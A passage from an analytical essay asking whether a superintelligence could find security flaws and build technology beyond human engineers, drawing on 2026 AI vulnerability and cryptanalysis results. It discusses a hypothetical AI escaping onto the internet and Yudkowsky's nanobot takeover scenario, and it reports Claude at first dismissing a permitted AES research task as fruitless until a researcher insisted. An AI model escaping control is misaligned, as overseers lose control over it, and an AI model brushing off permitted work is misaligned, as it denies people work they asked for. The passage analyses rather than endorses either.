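Background knowledge can reduce this. If the attacker knows that 90 per cent of these computers have one particular revision and the other seven are equally rare, H falls from 3 bits to about 0.75. A superintelligence would presumably know many regularities like this, such as which settings people never change. It would therefore need less additional information about a typical target than a human attacker does, and a few observations might supply it. The superintelligence would still be wrong about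 the clinic if the clinic had one of the rare chips and the superintelligence had no way to check.

A randomly chosen secret key is different because it has no regularities. Imagine someone producing a 128-bit key by flipping a coin 128 times. If K is the key and E is any evidence that has no connection with the coin flips, then for every possible key k

P(K = k | E) = P(K = k) = 1/2^128

If a 128-bit key is chosen by flipping a fair coin, a superintelligence that knew all of science and the complete life story of the person flipping the coin would be exactly as likely to guess the key as a child. Each guess would have about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of being right. Trying half the keys at 10^18 a second would take about five trillion years.

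Once someone uses the key, however, there is evidence about it. If an attacker has a long enough encrypted message and knows how it begins, usually only one key will turn the message into something sensible. The attacker then has enough information to identify the key and lacks only the computation to find it. No one has proved that there is no quick way to do this (such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP), and researchers have found weaknesses in some ciphers. To deny the attacker the information as well, a system must meet stricter conditions, for example by using a random, secret key that is as long as the message and never reused. Few systems do this, because such keys are so inconvenient to deliver.

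Side channels can also reveal information that the designers thought was secret. An eight-letter password has 208,827,064,576 possibilities, and an attacker who learns only whether each guess is right may have to try them all. But if the delay in the clinic's program reveals how many letters were correct, 26 guesses per letter are enough, or 208 in total. The missing-information argument therefore depends on nothing connected with the secret getting out. It is very strong for a key that nobody has used, and much weaker for one inside a busy machine that an attacker can observe.

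Raye points out that physical processes erase most traces of the past, and no reasoning can recover a state that left no trace. If the clinic's computer crashed last year without keeping a log, even a superintelligence might never learn why.

### Why engineers have to experiment

Even complete records may not reveal the cause of a fault. Suppose the clinic's computer crashes mainly in summer, when the room is hot and the clinic is busiest. If the hot days and the busy days were always the same days, ten more years of the same records would not show whether heat or workload was responsible. An engineer would test this by running a heavy workload in a cool room. Raye argues more generally that no amount of observation alone can distinguish certain causes, so a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would eventually have to leave the room and change something.

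Debugging a physical device often involves such problems. A circuit board may fail because of a hairline crack in one soldered joint. The design is correct, so studying it more carefully won't reveal the fault, and the engineer has to measure voltages on the board. A better reasoner would need fewer measurements. If the fault is somewhere along a chain of 1,000 joints, checking them in order could take nearly 1,000 measurements, while testing the middle, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on takes about ten. But if the fault is equally likely to be at any joint, even the cleverest engineer can't guarantee finding it with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, and needs access to the board to run them.

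*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a forum post, argues that building a new kind of machine would take many more tests than a scenario of Yudkowsky's allows. In the scenario, an AI orders proteins from a laboratory over the internet and gets somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones until the AI has nanobots (microscopic robots that copy themselves) and no longer needs humans. The post accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but it would still need some. Nobody has measured how the parts of such a machine would behave together, so the AI would need good laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

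The obvious counterexample is an experienced engineer who designs a complicated circuit board that works the first time. The author replies that this is possible because the board consists of chips that their makers have already tested thoroughly, so they behave very predictably when used as specified. No comparable catalogue of tested parts exists for nanobots.

One commenter objects that this kind of argument would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold, something AlphaFold did years ago. The author answers that proteins are chains of a few well-known building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing what it does. Another reader adds that AlphaFold's predictions are still unreliable for some parts of proteins. These answers limit what the example shows, but people who expected the problem to need far more experiments were wrong.

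### How far simulation can replace experiments

Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter extremely well, so a superintelligence might simulate its experiments instead of doing them. But an exact simulation is usually impossible. A complete description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with only two possible states, takes 2^300 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a grain of dust has vastly more than 300 particles. A superintelligence that had just escaped onto the internet would also have limited computing power, and one reader of the post objects that it might need nanotechnology to build enough computers to design nanotechnology.

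Approximations make simulation much more useful than this suggests. Chemists use density functional theory to get fairly accurate results for molecules in a small fraction of the time a full calculation would take. They can check a fast method against a slower, more reliable one or against published measurements. Once researchers understand a component well, they can stop simulating its insides, as circuit designers do with transistors. Better methods appear every few years, and a superintelligence could perhaps invent several decades' worth quickly.

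A design can also allow for what its designers don't know. In *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter quotes, the engineer Eric Drexler notes that people built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Aircraft wings stay on because engineers make them stronger than their calculations require, in case the metal has flaws. He adds that nobody can predict the swirls inside a water pipe, but the water still comes out of the tap. The post's author accepts this, but thinks engineers had to experiment a great deal to find designs in which the unknown details don't matter, such as a reliable transistor.

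Much depends on how often the superintelligence would be wrong. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps that must all succeed. The plan has about a 37 per cent chance of working if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and about a 90 per cent chance if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. A reasoner that made a tenth as many mistakes could therefore attempt things in one go that people would have to test in stages. It could also try ten plans at once, and if each had an independent 37 per cent chance of working, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one worked. But the plans would not be independent if they all relied on the same false belief about how a molecule behaves, which is the kind of error an experiment would reveal.

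Simulation also leaves out a chip's defects unless somebody measures them. It represents the chip as designed, with every wire the right width and every memory cell alike, but the chip in the clinic's computer has its own small faults. This matters a great deal for attacks that depend on those faults, such as Rowhammer, which relies on weak memory cells.

### Where the limits matter most

*Limits to Learning*, another forum post, argues that data limits any intelligence. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could generate practically unlimited data by playing against itself. The author thinks this was possible only because people designed Go, so a simulated game is identical to a real one. The real world has no such source of data, and anyone attempting something new in it will usually fail a few times first.

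For experiments, software is much more like Go than like the rest of reality, because a copy of a program is identical to the original and a test can take a thousandth of a second. If the program is available to download, an attacker with 1,000 computers could run more than 80 billion such tests a day without anyone noticing, so the need for experiments hardly slows the attacker down. Limits on computation still rule out trying every input, but the attacker can look for a shortcut and needs only one flaw. The main things the attacker can't get from intelligence and testing are facts about the particular target, such as its settings and keys.

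Hardware is slower to test. The slowest configurations in the FLIPPYRAM study required a two-hour wait, which would limit a Rowhammer attacker to 12 tests a day on each computer. Manufacturing a revised chip takes months. A superintelligence could plan its tests better than people do, but it would still have to wait for the results.

How much an attacker has to experiment depends on access to the design or code, as well as on whether the target is hardware or software. A computer can simulate a processor's logic exactly, so an attacker who had the design could search it for flaws like Spectre almost as if it were software. But processor makers usually keep their designs secret, and without them the attacker would have to experiment on the chips. A bank's own software may run only on the bank's servers. An attacker who can't get a copy has to test it there, where the bank can limit the number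 of attempts and may notice the failures.

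## What AI systems have found in software and firmware that experts missed

An AI system can search open-source software for flaws without secret access and can experiment freely, so its success depends mostly on how well it reasons and how long it searches. Specialists have inspected some of this software for decades. The discoveries of 2026 are therefore fairly direct evidence on whether well-inspected systems still contain serious flaws that better reasoning could find.

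### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, but didn't release it to the general public. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* lists some of the model's early discoveries. One flaw let an attacker crash any machine running a certain operating system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

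A faulty line can run many times without doing any harm. If a million patients with names of ordinary length booked appointments at the clinic, the booking program would run its faulty line a million times and nothing would go wrong. Fuzzers, the programs that do much of this testing, generate huge numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. If each test had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the FFmpeg flaw, five million tests would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it, so the flaw probably needed a much rarer input. Someone who understands what a line does can work out such an input instead of waiting for a fuzzer to generate it.

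Mythos Preview also did well on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model gets some code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to TechSpot, it scored 83.1 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, scored 66.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often. But because the model doesn't have to discover the flaw, the benchmark is better evidence of skill at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

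Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws is harder to judge, because earlier models were already finding many. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found severe flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours of computing time. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, who used the company's programming agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. Carlini said he had never found one before.

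However, Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, found that Opus 4.6 missed about three quarters of a set of known flaws, even with good instructions and tools. Each flaw lay within a single function, a small named piece of a program. The model also raised many false alarms and gave different results from one run to the next. Walker's employer, ZeroPath, sells a system built around such models, so it benefits from the conclusion that a model alone isn't enough. But Anthropic's list of successes couldn't have revealed these misses.

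The results from Project Glasswing suggest that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws too. The Decoder reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had caught. Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product. Still, the partners may have looked harder the second time, so we can't tell from the count alone how much of the increase came from a better model.

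### Why a candidate is not yet a flaw

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the bugs its models have found in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for May, when the programme was about six months old.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
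| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces, before anyone has sorted the results. Suspicions can easily be wrong. For example, a model might read the line where the clinic's program stores a name and report a missing length check, not knowing that another part of the program had already cut every name to 20 letters. The line would look just as unsafe, but no patient could exploit it.

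Language models also tend to report bugs that don't exist. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked several models to fix programs without giving them any way to check the result. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs, and damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. Often a model kept adding and removing the same changes indefinitely.

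Anthropic's findings hold up much better, probably in part because someone can run the software and see whether it fails. The outside firms reproduce each problem before they confirm it. But the 94.2 per cent does not apply to the whole list, because the programme gives priority to reviewing findings that look severe. The firms also count a flaw as real if somebody else had already reported it, or if it lies in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of the programme's impact, although a slow one.

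The models are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that, by May, Anthropic or the outside firms had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. So more than a third of the findings were either false or less serious than the model rated them.

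The lower bound is enough to argue that experts miss a great deal. If all 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed were false alarms, there would still be about 6,000 real flaws, minus those that somebody had already reported. The true total is probably much higher, but people can't check the candidates fast enough to find out. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take more than three years, even if the models produced no new candidates.

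### Whether a fuzzer would have found them anyway

Finding many flaws doesn't by itself show that a system reasoned, since more automated testing might have found the same ones. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to find bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for this kind of software, runs continuously. BigSleep uses a language model to review newly added code once a day and writes a test to demonstrate each bug it suspects.

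From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. When Groß counted only reports classified as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led 178 to 95. Many of those were duplicates or had led to no change in the code. Without them, BigSleep had found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37. Which system led depended on what Groß counted, so other comparisons based on raw numbers of reports deserve some suspicion.

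The two systems often found different flaws. Both found about 25 per cent of the flaws reported, and separate experiments with flaws reported since 2023 suggested that the overlap could be roughly 60 per cent. By either figure, many flaws could be found by only one method. Groß recommends that companies use both.

The overlap also allows a rough guess at how many flaws both systems missed. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the systems searched independently, the total number N would be about

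N ≈ (45 × 37)/m

where m is the number that both found. Suppose the overlap is a share of all the distinct flaws. At 25 per cent, m is about 16. The two systems then found 66 different flaws out of an estimated 104, and missed 38. At 60 per cent, m is about 31, and they missed only about three out of 54. The answer is therefore very sensitive to the overlap, and the assumptions behind the formula are doubtful, since some flaws suit one method better than the other. The formula also can't count flaws that neither system could ever find, and the large-gap view predicts that a superintelligence would find exactly such flaws.

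### The flaw in server firmware

In late 2026 Google and Anthropic described a flaw that each company's AI had found independently in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware. This firmware runs first when a computer starts, then loads the operating system. It can load the system over a network instead of from the computer's own disk, which is convenient for companies setting up hundreds of servers. The flaw was in the code for starting up over a network.

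The mistake was similar to the one in the clinic's booking program, but with an oversized network message instead of a long name. The clinic's programmer forgot about length, while the firmware's programmers considered it but got the arithmetic wrong. A reviewer may find the second kind of error harder to notice because the code seems to deal with the problem.

The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the faulty calculation to April 2008. In November 2010 programmers carried it over into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Anthropic says maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and fuzzing projects tested it (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*). In January 2024 researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package's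 IPv6 code but missed this one.

Google's firmware security team found the EDK II flaw in May 2026. Its system, built on the company's Gemini models, compares suspected flaws with one another, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. Anthropic's unreleased research model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a repair and tests for it, which the company's researchers checked. EDK II's maintainers published their warning on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

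The flaw was not public when either model found it, which avoids the main difficulty with the test that Habryka proposed. Anthropic's discovery is also one of the few cases where the role of experiments is fairly clear, because the model found the flaw by reading the code. This is good evidence that understanding can replace tests when the task is to find a mistake in available code.

The discovery is weaker evidence that the best experts could not have found the flaw. The package had been without a designated maintainer since the middle of 2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. Auditors who reviewed it may have had a few days and many other files to read. Two AI systems found the flaw within about four months, after people had missed it for 18 years, which suggests that it was not very hard to find for a patient reader with enough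 skill. Perhaps few such people had ever spent a few hours reading those lines.

To use the flaw, according to The Hacker News, an attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time when it is starting up that way. The attacker can then crash the machine, but to run their own code they must also know exactly which firmware build it has. Google's team did this in a laboratory and started a computer with an unapproved operating system while Secure Boot, a protection meant to prevent that, was still on. The flaw was found in source code, which doesn't show which build a particular company's servers are running, so the engineering objection still applies to the attack, though it was little obstacle to the discovery. The flaw will remain useful for a while because Anthropic expects the repair to take months to reach machines in use (*Finding and fixing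 an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware*, 2026).

### Five chains of flaws

An attacker often needs more than one flaw, because a well-designed system has further barriers behind the first. A browser, for example, runs the programs in web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep them away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who gets control of such a program still has to escape the sandbox, usually through another flaw.

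Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks developed over a few months with an unreleased research model. The attacks on Chrome and Safari needed a single click from the user. The attack on Linux ran the attacker's code without any action by the user, and the attack on Windows remotely disabled the machine. The fifth attack bypassed the Android lock screen and, according to Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026), extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone.

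TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that the Chrome attack combined four flaws to run code outside the sandbox, and that no one has confirmed any use of these methods in real attacks. Developers have since fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

Chains of flaws are better evidence for the large-gap view than single flaws, because they depend on how parts of a system interact. An attacker has to understand what each flaw provides, because the next flaw in the chain needs it. A maintainer with a long list of repairs might well leave one of these flaws until last, because it does little harm by itself.

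On the other hand, human specialists have built chains like these for years, so the attacks are not new in kind. How much of the result can be attributed to the model also depends on how much its researchers guided it. If an expert chose the flaws and explained how to join them, the result would mostly show what an expert can do with a fast assistant. The April results are more informative on this point because Mythos Preview, according to Infosecurity Magazine, autonomously found and joined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. However, that attack required an ordinary user's access to begin with, and the later attacks had conditions too. The browser attack requires someone to click on something, and the phone attack presumably requires the attacker to have the phone. An attacker could meet these conditions fairly easily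 when targeting the public at large, but much less easily when targeting a particular machine that its owner has isolated.

### Flaws that do not cause a crash

Suppose the clinic's program lets any patient cancel any other patient's appointment. Every name fits into its space and the program never crashes, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes would miss the flaw. This is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as a case in which software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work.

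The "oracle" in the title is whatever a tester uses to recognise that a program has gone wrong. A crash signals trouble in almost any program, so one testing tool can look for crashes in thousands of them. The rule that patients may cancel only their own appointments is specific to this program, and perhaps nobody wrote it down. To notice the flaw, a reader has to infer what the clinic wants and compare it with what the code does. A reader who looked only at what this code does would miss the flaw, although Yudkowsky criticised readers for thinking about what code is supposed to do.

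The study, by Marius Fleischer and three colleagues, compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs. The researchers tested the models on known logic bugs and also looked for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. If that result holds more widely, success depends mostly on the model rather than on the procedure engineers build around it, so better models should find more of these flaws with little extra human work. But the study compared only four methods, and a more complicated one may yet do better.

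Success on old bugs is also weaker evidence than success on unknown ones, because a model may have read about the old ones in training. Some of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are better evidence because nobody had published them before. About one in eight of the 95 official vulnerability records Anthropic lists involves a failure to check someone's identity or permission, or whether data is authentic. One such flaw would have let wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, accept forged certificates for any website. Computers use certificates to check that they are connected to the real site, such as a bank's, and a program that accepts forged ones can otherwise work correctly.

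### Whether people could understand what the AI found

These results are strong evidence that human review misses many flaws, even in software that many people depend on and specialists have tested for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its models also found bugs that had gone undetected for years while they were trying to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. An engineer can no longer argue that a widely used program is probably safe because experts would have noticed any serious flaw by now.

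But the flaws are mostly of familiar kinds. Of the 95 records on Anthropic's list, nearly half involve writing outside the memory set aside for some data, the mistake in the clinic's program. Including two related kinds of memory error brings the share to about two thirds. Only one record is labelled "other", and it is described as a memory error too. Programmers probably missed these flaws because there was too much code to read carefully enough, and the AI systems read more of it, with more care. In Bostrom's terms, speed and numbers could account for most of what the AI systems achieved, without any kind of thinking that people lack.

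Carlini's remark about the Linux flaws shows how hard it is to separate an AI's greater ability from the greater amount of work it can do. Carlini, a specialist, had never found a flaw of that kind before he found several with an AI's help. For him, the model provided a new ability as well as more hours of work. But other people had found such flaws before, and he could understand the new ones as soon as he saw them.

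The record is also biased toward flaws that people can understand. Outside firms have to reproduce a flaw and write a report on it, and maintainers have to understand the problem well enough to repair it. If a model described a flaw that reviewers couldn't follow, they might reject it as false or put it aside. The firms had rejected 367 findings by November. Most were probably wrong, but a list of confirmed flaws would contain few incomprehensible ones even if the models had found many. This bias is weaker when a model supplies a working exploit, because a reviewer can run it and see the result without understanding how it works.

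An unexplained exploit would therefore be the most persuasive evidence for discoveries beyond human comprehension. Specialists would have to confirm that it worked and still be unable to say why after months of study with full access to the code, the hardware and a record of everything that happened. An exploit with a long explanation would not qualify, because a team could check a thousand steps one at a time even if nobody could keep them all in mind at once, and each step might be ordinary.

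A new kind of flaw that people understood once they saw it, as Rowhammer was in 2014, would be a less dramatic finding but still an important one. Nearly all the published flaws are of known kinds, so an AI that discovered a new kind before any human suspected it would show that it could go beyond them.

Even an exploit that nobody could explain might come from blind search rather than understanding, as Thompson's circuit did. To rule this out, researchers could ask the AI to predict, before any test, which other machines the exploit would work on. If the AI were consistently right while specialists did no better than guessing, it would have understood something about those machines that the specialists did not.

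## How much room there is above the best human engineers

A competent programmer who reads the faulty line in the clinic's booking program will find the missing length check. A superintelligence could improve on this only by finding it sooner. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance, and a task this simple has hardly any. The large-gap view is right only if there is a lot of headroom in at least some technical fields, and some of its critics argue that good engineers leave little headroom.

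Headroom above the best humans is hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible performance at most tasks. When an AI beats the best humans, its margin is a lower bound on the headroom. In chess, for example, engines lead by about 1,000 rating points, so the headroom is at least that large. An AI's failure to beat the best humans doesn't rule out headroom, because a better system might still succeed. Setting an upper bound usually requires a proof, and few such proofs exist outside simple games and small circuits.

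### What engineers can get out of an old machine

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum essay, argues that engineers soon reach the limits of a given type of machine. It responds to the idea of "foom", in which an AI makes itself many orders of magnitude more capable within days or hours. The essay relies on Pareto optimality. A design is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve one important quality without making another worse. Larger cars are safer, for example, but use more fuel. In a young field, designs are so far from this point that engineers can improve several qualities at once, but these easy gains run out as the field matures.

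The essay's main example is video games. Every few years new hardware made new kinds of game possible, and programmers such as John Carmack quickly learned to use nearly all of its capacity. No engineer, however clever, is likely to run Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for building games, on a graphics card from 2000, let alone on an Atari 2600 console from 1977. People did not need decades to explore each machine, so by this reasoning a superintelligence would find little that they missed.

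The Atari example is convincing evidence that hardware limits performance. Nobody could fit the scenery of a modern game into the console's 128 bytes of working memory. But an attacker doesn't need to get more performance out of a machine than its best programmers did. Rowhammer, for example, doesn't make a memory chip any faster. A console could be running games as well as it ever will and still have many undiscovered vulnerabilities. Game programmers also had unusually good reasons to reach the limit, because customers could see the difference on the screen. The server firmware with the 18-year-old flaw started computers without any problems, so few people had a reason to look at it again.

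The essay applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produced similar brain circuits in several distant lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks. The author therefore thinks that a sudden, very large improvement in the efficiency of AI software is possible but unlikely. Even if this is right about learning in general, evolution never selected brains for reading programs, so a brain could be close to the best general learner for its size and energy use and still be far from the best possible reader of code.

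### How people become experts

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala is more optimistic about headroom, drawing on research into human expertise. According to this research, experts have built up good mental representations, which they use to judge what matters in a situation, what to expect next and what usually works. They mostly recognise a situation as a familiar type. Novices often choose badly even after weighing their options carefully, because they don't know which facts are relevant.

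One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and too hot for a small fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was in the basement, which he had not known existed. He recognized that something was wrong because the scene didn't match his representation of a kitchen fire. To work out the cause, he would have needed what Sotala calls mental simulation, which is imagining how a situation might have come about or what an action would lead to.

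People develop these representations through practice, but only if they find out how well they did. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions, which found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists performed badly. A forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. In some of the professions that did badly, people with long experience are not much better than novices.

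Sotala thinks AI could be substantially better than humans at both pattern recognition and simulation. He accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors in a weather model grow with time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. But he points out that people aren't necessarily close to these limits.

Code reviewers seem to get poor feedback. A reviewer who misses a flaw usually never hears about it, and the auditors of the server firmware may still have believed they had done a good job. If Sotala's account is right, even very experienced reviewers could be well below the best possible performance. An AI company can plant flaws in millions of programs and tell a model which ones it missed, which is feedback that human reviewers rarely get. This works best for kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant.

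The forum essay treats that sort of advantage as less impressive than it looks, arguing that AlphaZero learned no more than a person would from the same number of games and just played far more of them. But an attacker can easily practice many times on downloadable software, so needing a lot of practice to learn wouldn't make its target any safer.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Cryptography is a good field for testing these ideas, because researchers publish the best known attack on each system and estimate how many steps it takes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two improved attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had developed. These attacks exploit weaknesses in the mathematics, whereas the flaws the model had previously found in encryption software were programmers' mistakes.

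The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices have symmetries; a square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry, but Mythos Preview found one.

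For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the symmetry reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step takes equally long in both attacks, the older one would have taken about 28,000 years on that server.

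Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and check the attack. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mainly advised the model on things like keeping track of ideas. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The cryptographer Matthew Green says in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and that the model applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than people had.

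The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values. The model devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker doesn't have to try them all. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the old one.

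Claude at first refused to take the AES task seriously. It ended its early runs by saying there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher sent a few short messages insisting on original research, and three days later the model had the idea for the fingerprint. This fits the forum essay's remark that AI systems trained on human thought reproduce human biases. It also suggests that some of these biases are easy to overcome, since a little encouragement was enough here.

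Neither attack affected any system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and it remains impractical to attack at its larger key sizes. The designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that they withdrew it from the competition. The AES attack covers only seven of the ten rounds, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. At 10^18 messages a second, that would take more than a million years.

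Anthropic also described some less finished results, which make the pattern clearer.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 messages, less than an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of messages, 2^90 decryptions | Practical to carry out |
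| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 messages | 200 to 800 times as fast |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Various | Less than 10 times better |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-powered devices, and far fewer people have tried to break it than AES. The gain was enormous for LEA and modest for AES, as one would expect if the room for improvement depends largely on how hard people have already looked. But five rows are too few to establish a rule, and the company chose which results to describe.

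Green gives another reason why fields differ. Designers of ciphers such as AES make them messy so that attackers have little structure to exploit. Public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it, can't be messy in the same way. They need mathematics that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a hidden shortcut for the owner. People know only a handful of suitable problems, and few researchers have studied them. Green therefore expects AI to make more progress on public-key systems than on ciphers such as AES.

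### The lattice papers and the joint statement

Anthropic's November 2026 papers on lattices gave some support to that expectation. Their main result is a faster attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, which runs only on quantum computers. NIST's new standards for protection against quantum computers use lattices of this type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, gives the new attack's running time as n^(O(log n)) for fixed rank, where n measures the size of each structured part and the rank is the number of parts.

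This grows much more slowly than an exponential. When n doubles from 512 to 1,024, 2^n rises from 2^512 to 2^1024, but n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2^81 to 2^100. The actual attack requires an enormous amount of additional computation that this comparison leaves out. Against the smallest version of the standards, it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while older attacks need much less computation. As with the method that Szeider analysed, the improvement appears only on problems far larger than anyone uses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use these standards to do nothing for now.

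Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, and asks AI companies to publish which systems withstood their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. These records would be very useful for estimating headroom, because a list of successes doesn't show how often a strong AI system searched hard and found nothing.

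A few days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic systems used on the internet while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they have been there from the start. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

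The statement doesn't name the affected systems or describe the methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that nobody has disclosed whether the weaknesses only undermine some assumptions or break a system completely. Official descriptions also differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice from the US National Security Agency that calls the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement that found no immediate and widespread threat.

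The joint statement is therefore evidence that human cryptographers left room for improvement in systems that people rely on, but it doesn't show how much. The companies seem to take the discoveries seriously, because they had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They may be worried about what later models will find as well as what these ones found.

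### The factoring records

RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Each public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Researchers measure progress in factoring against a published list of challenge numbers.

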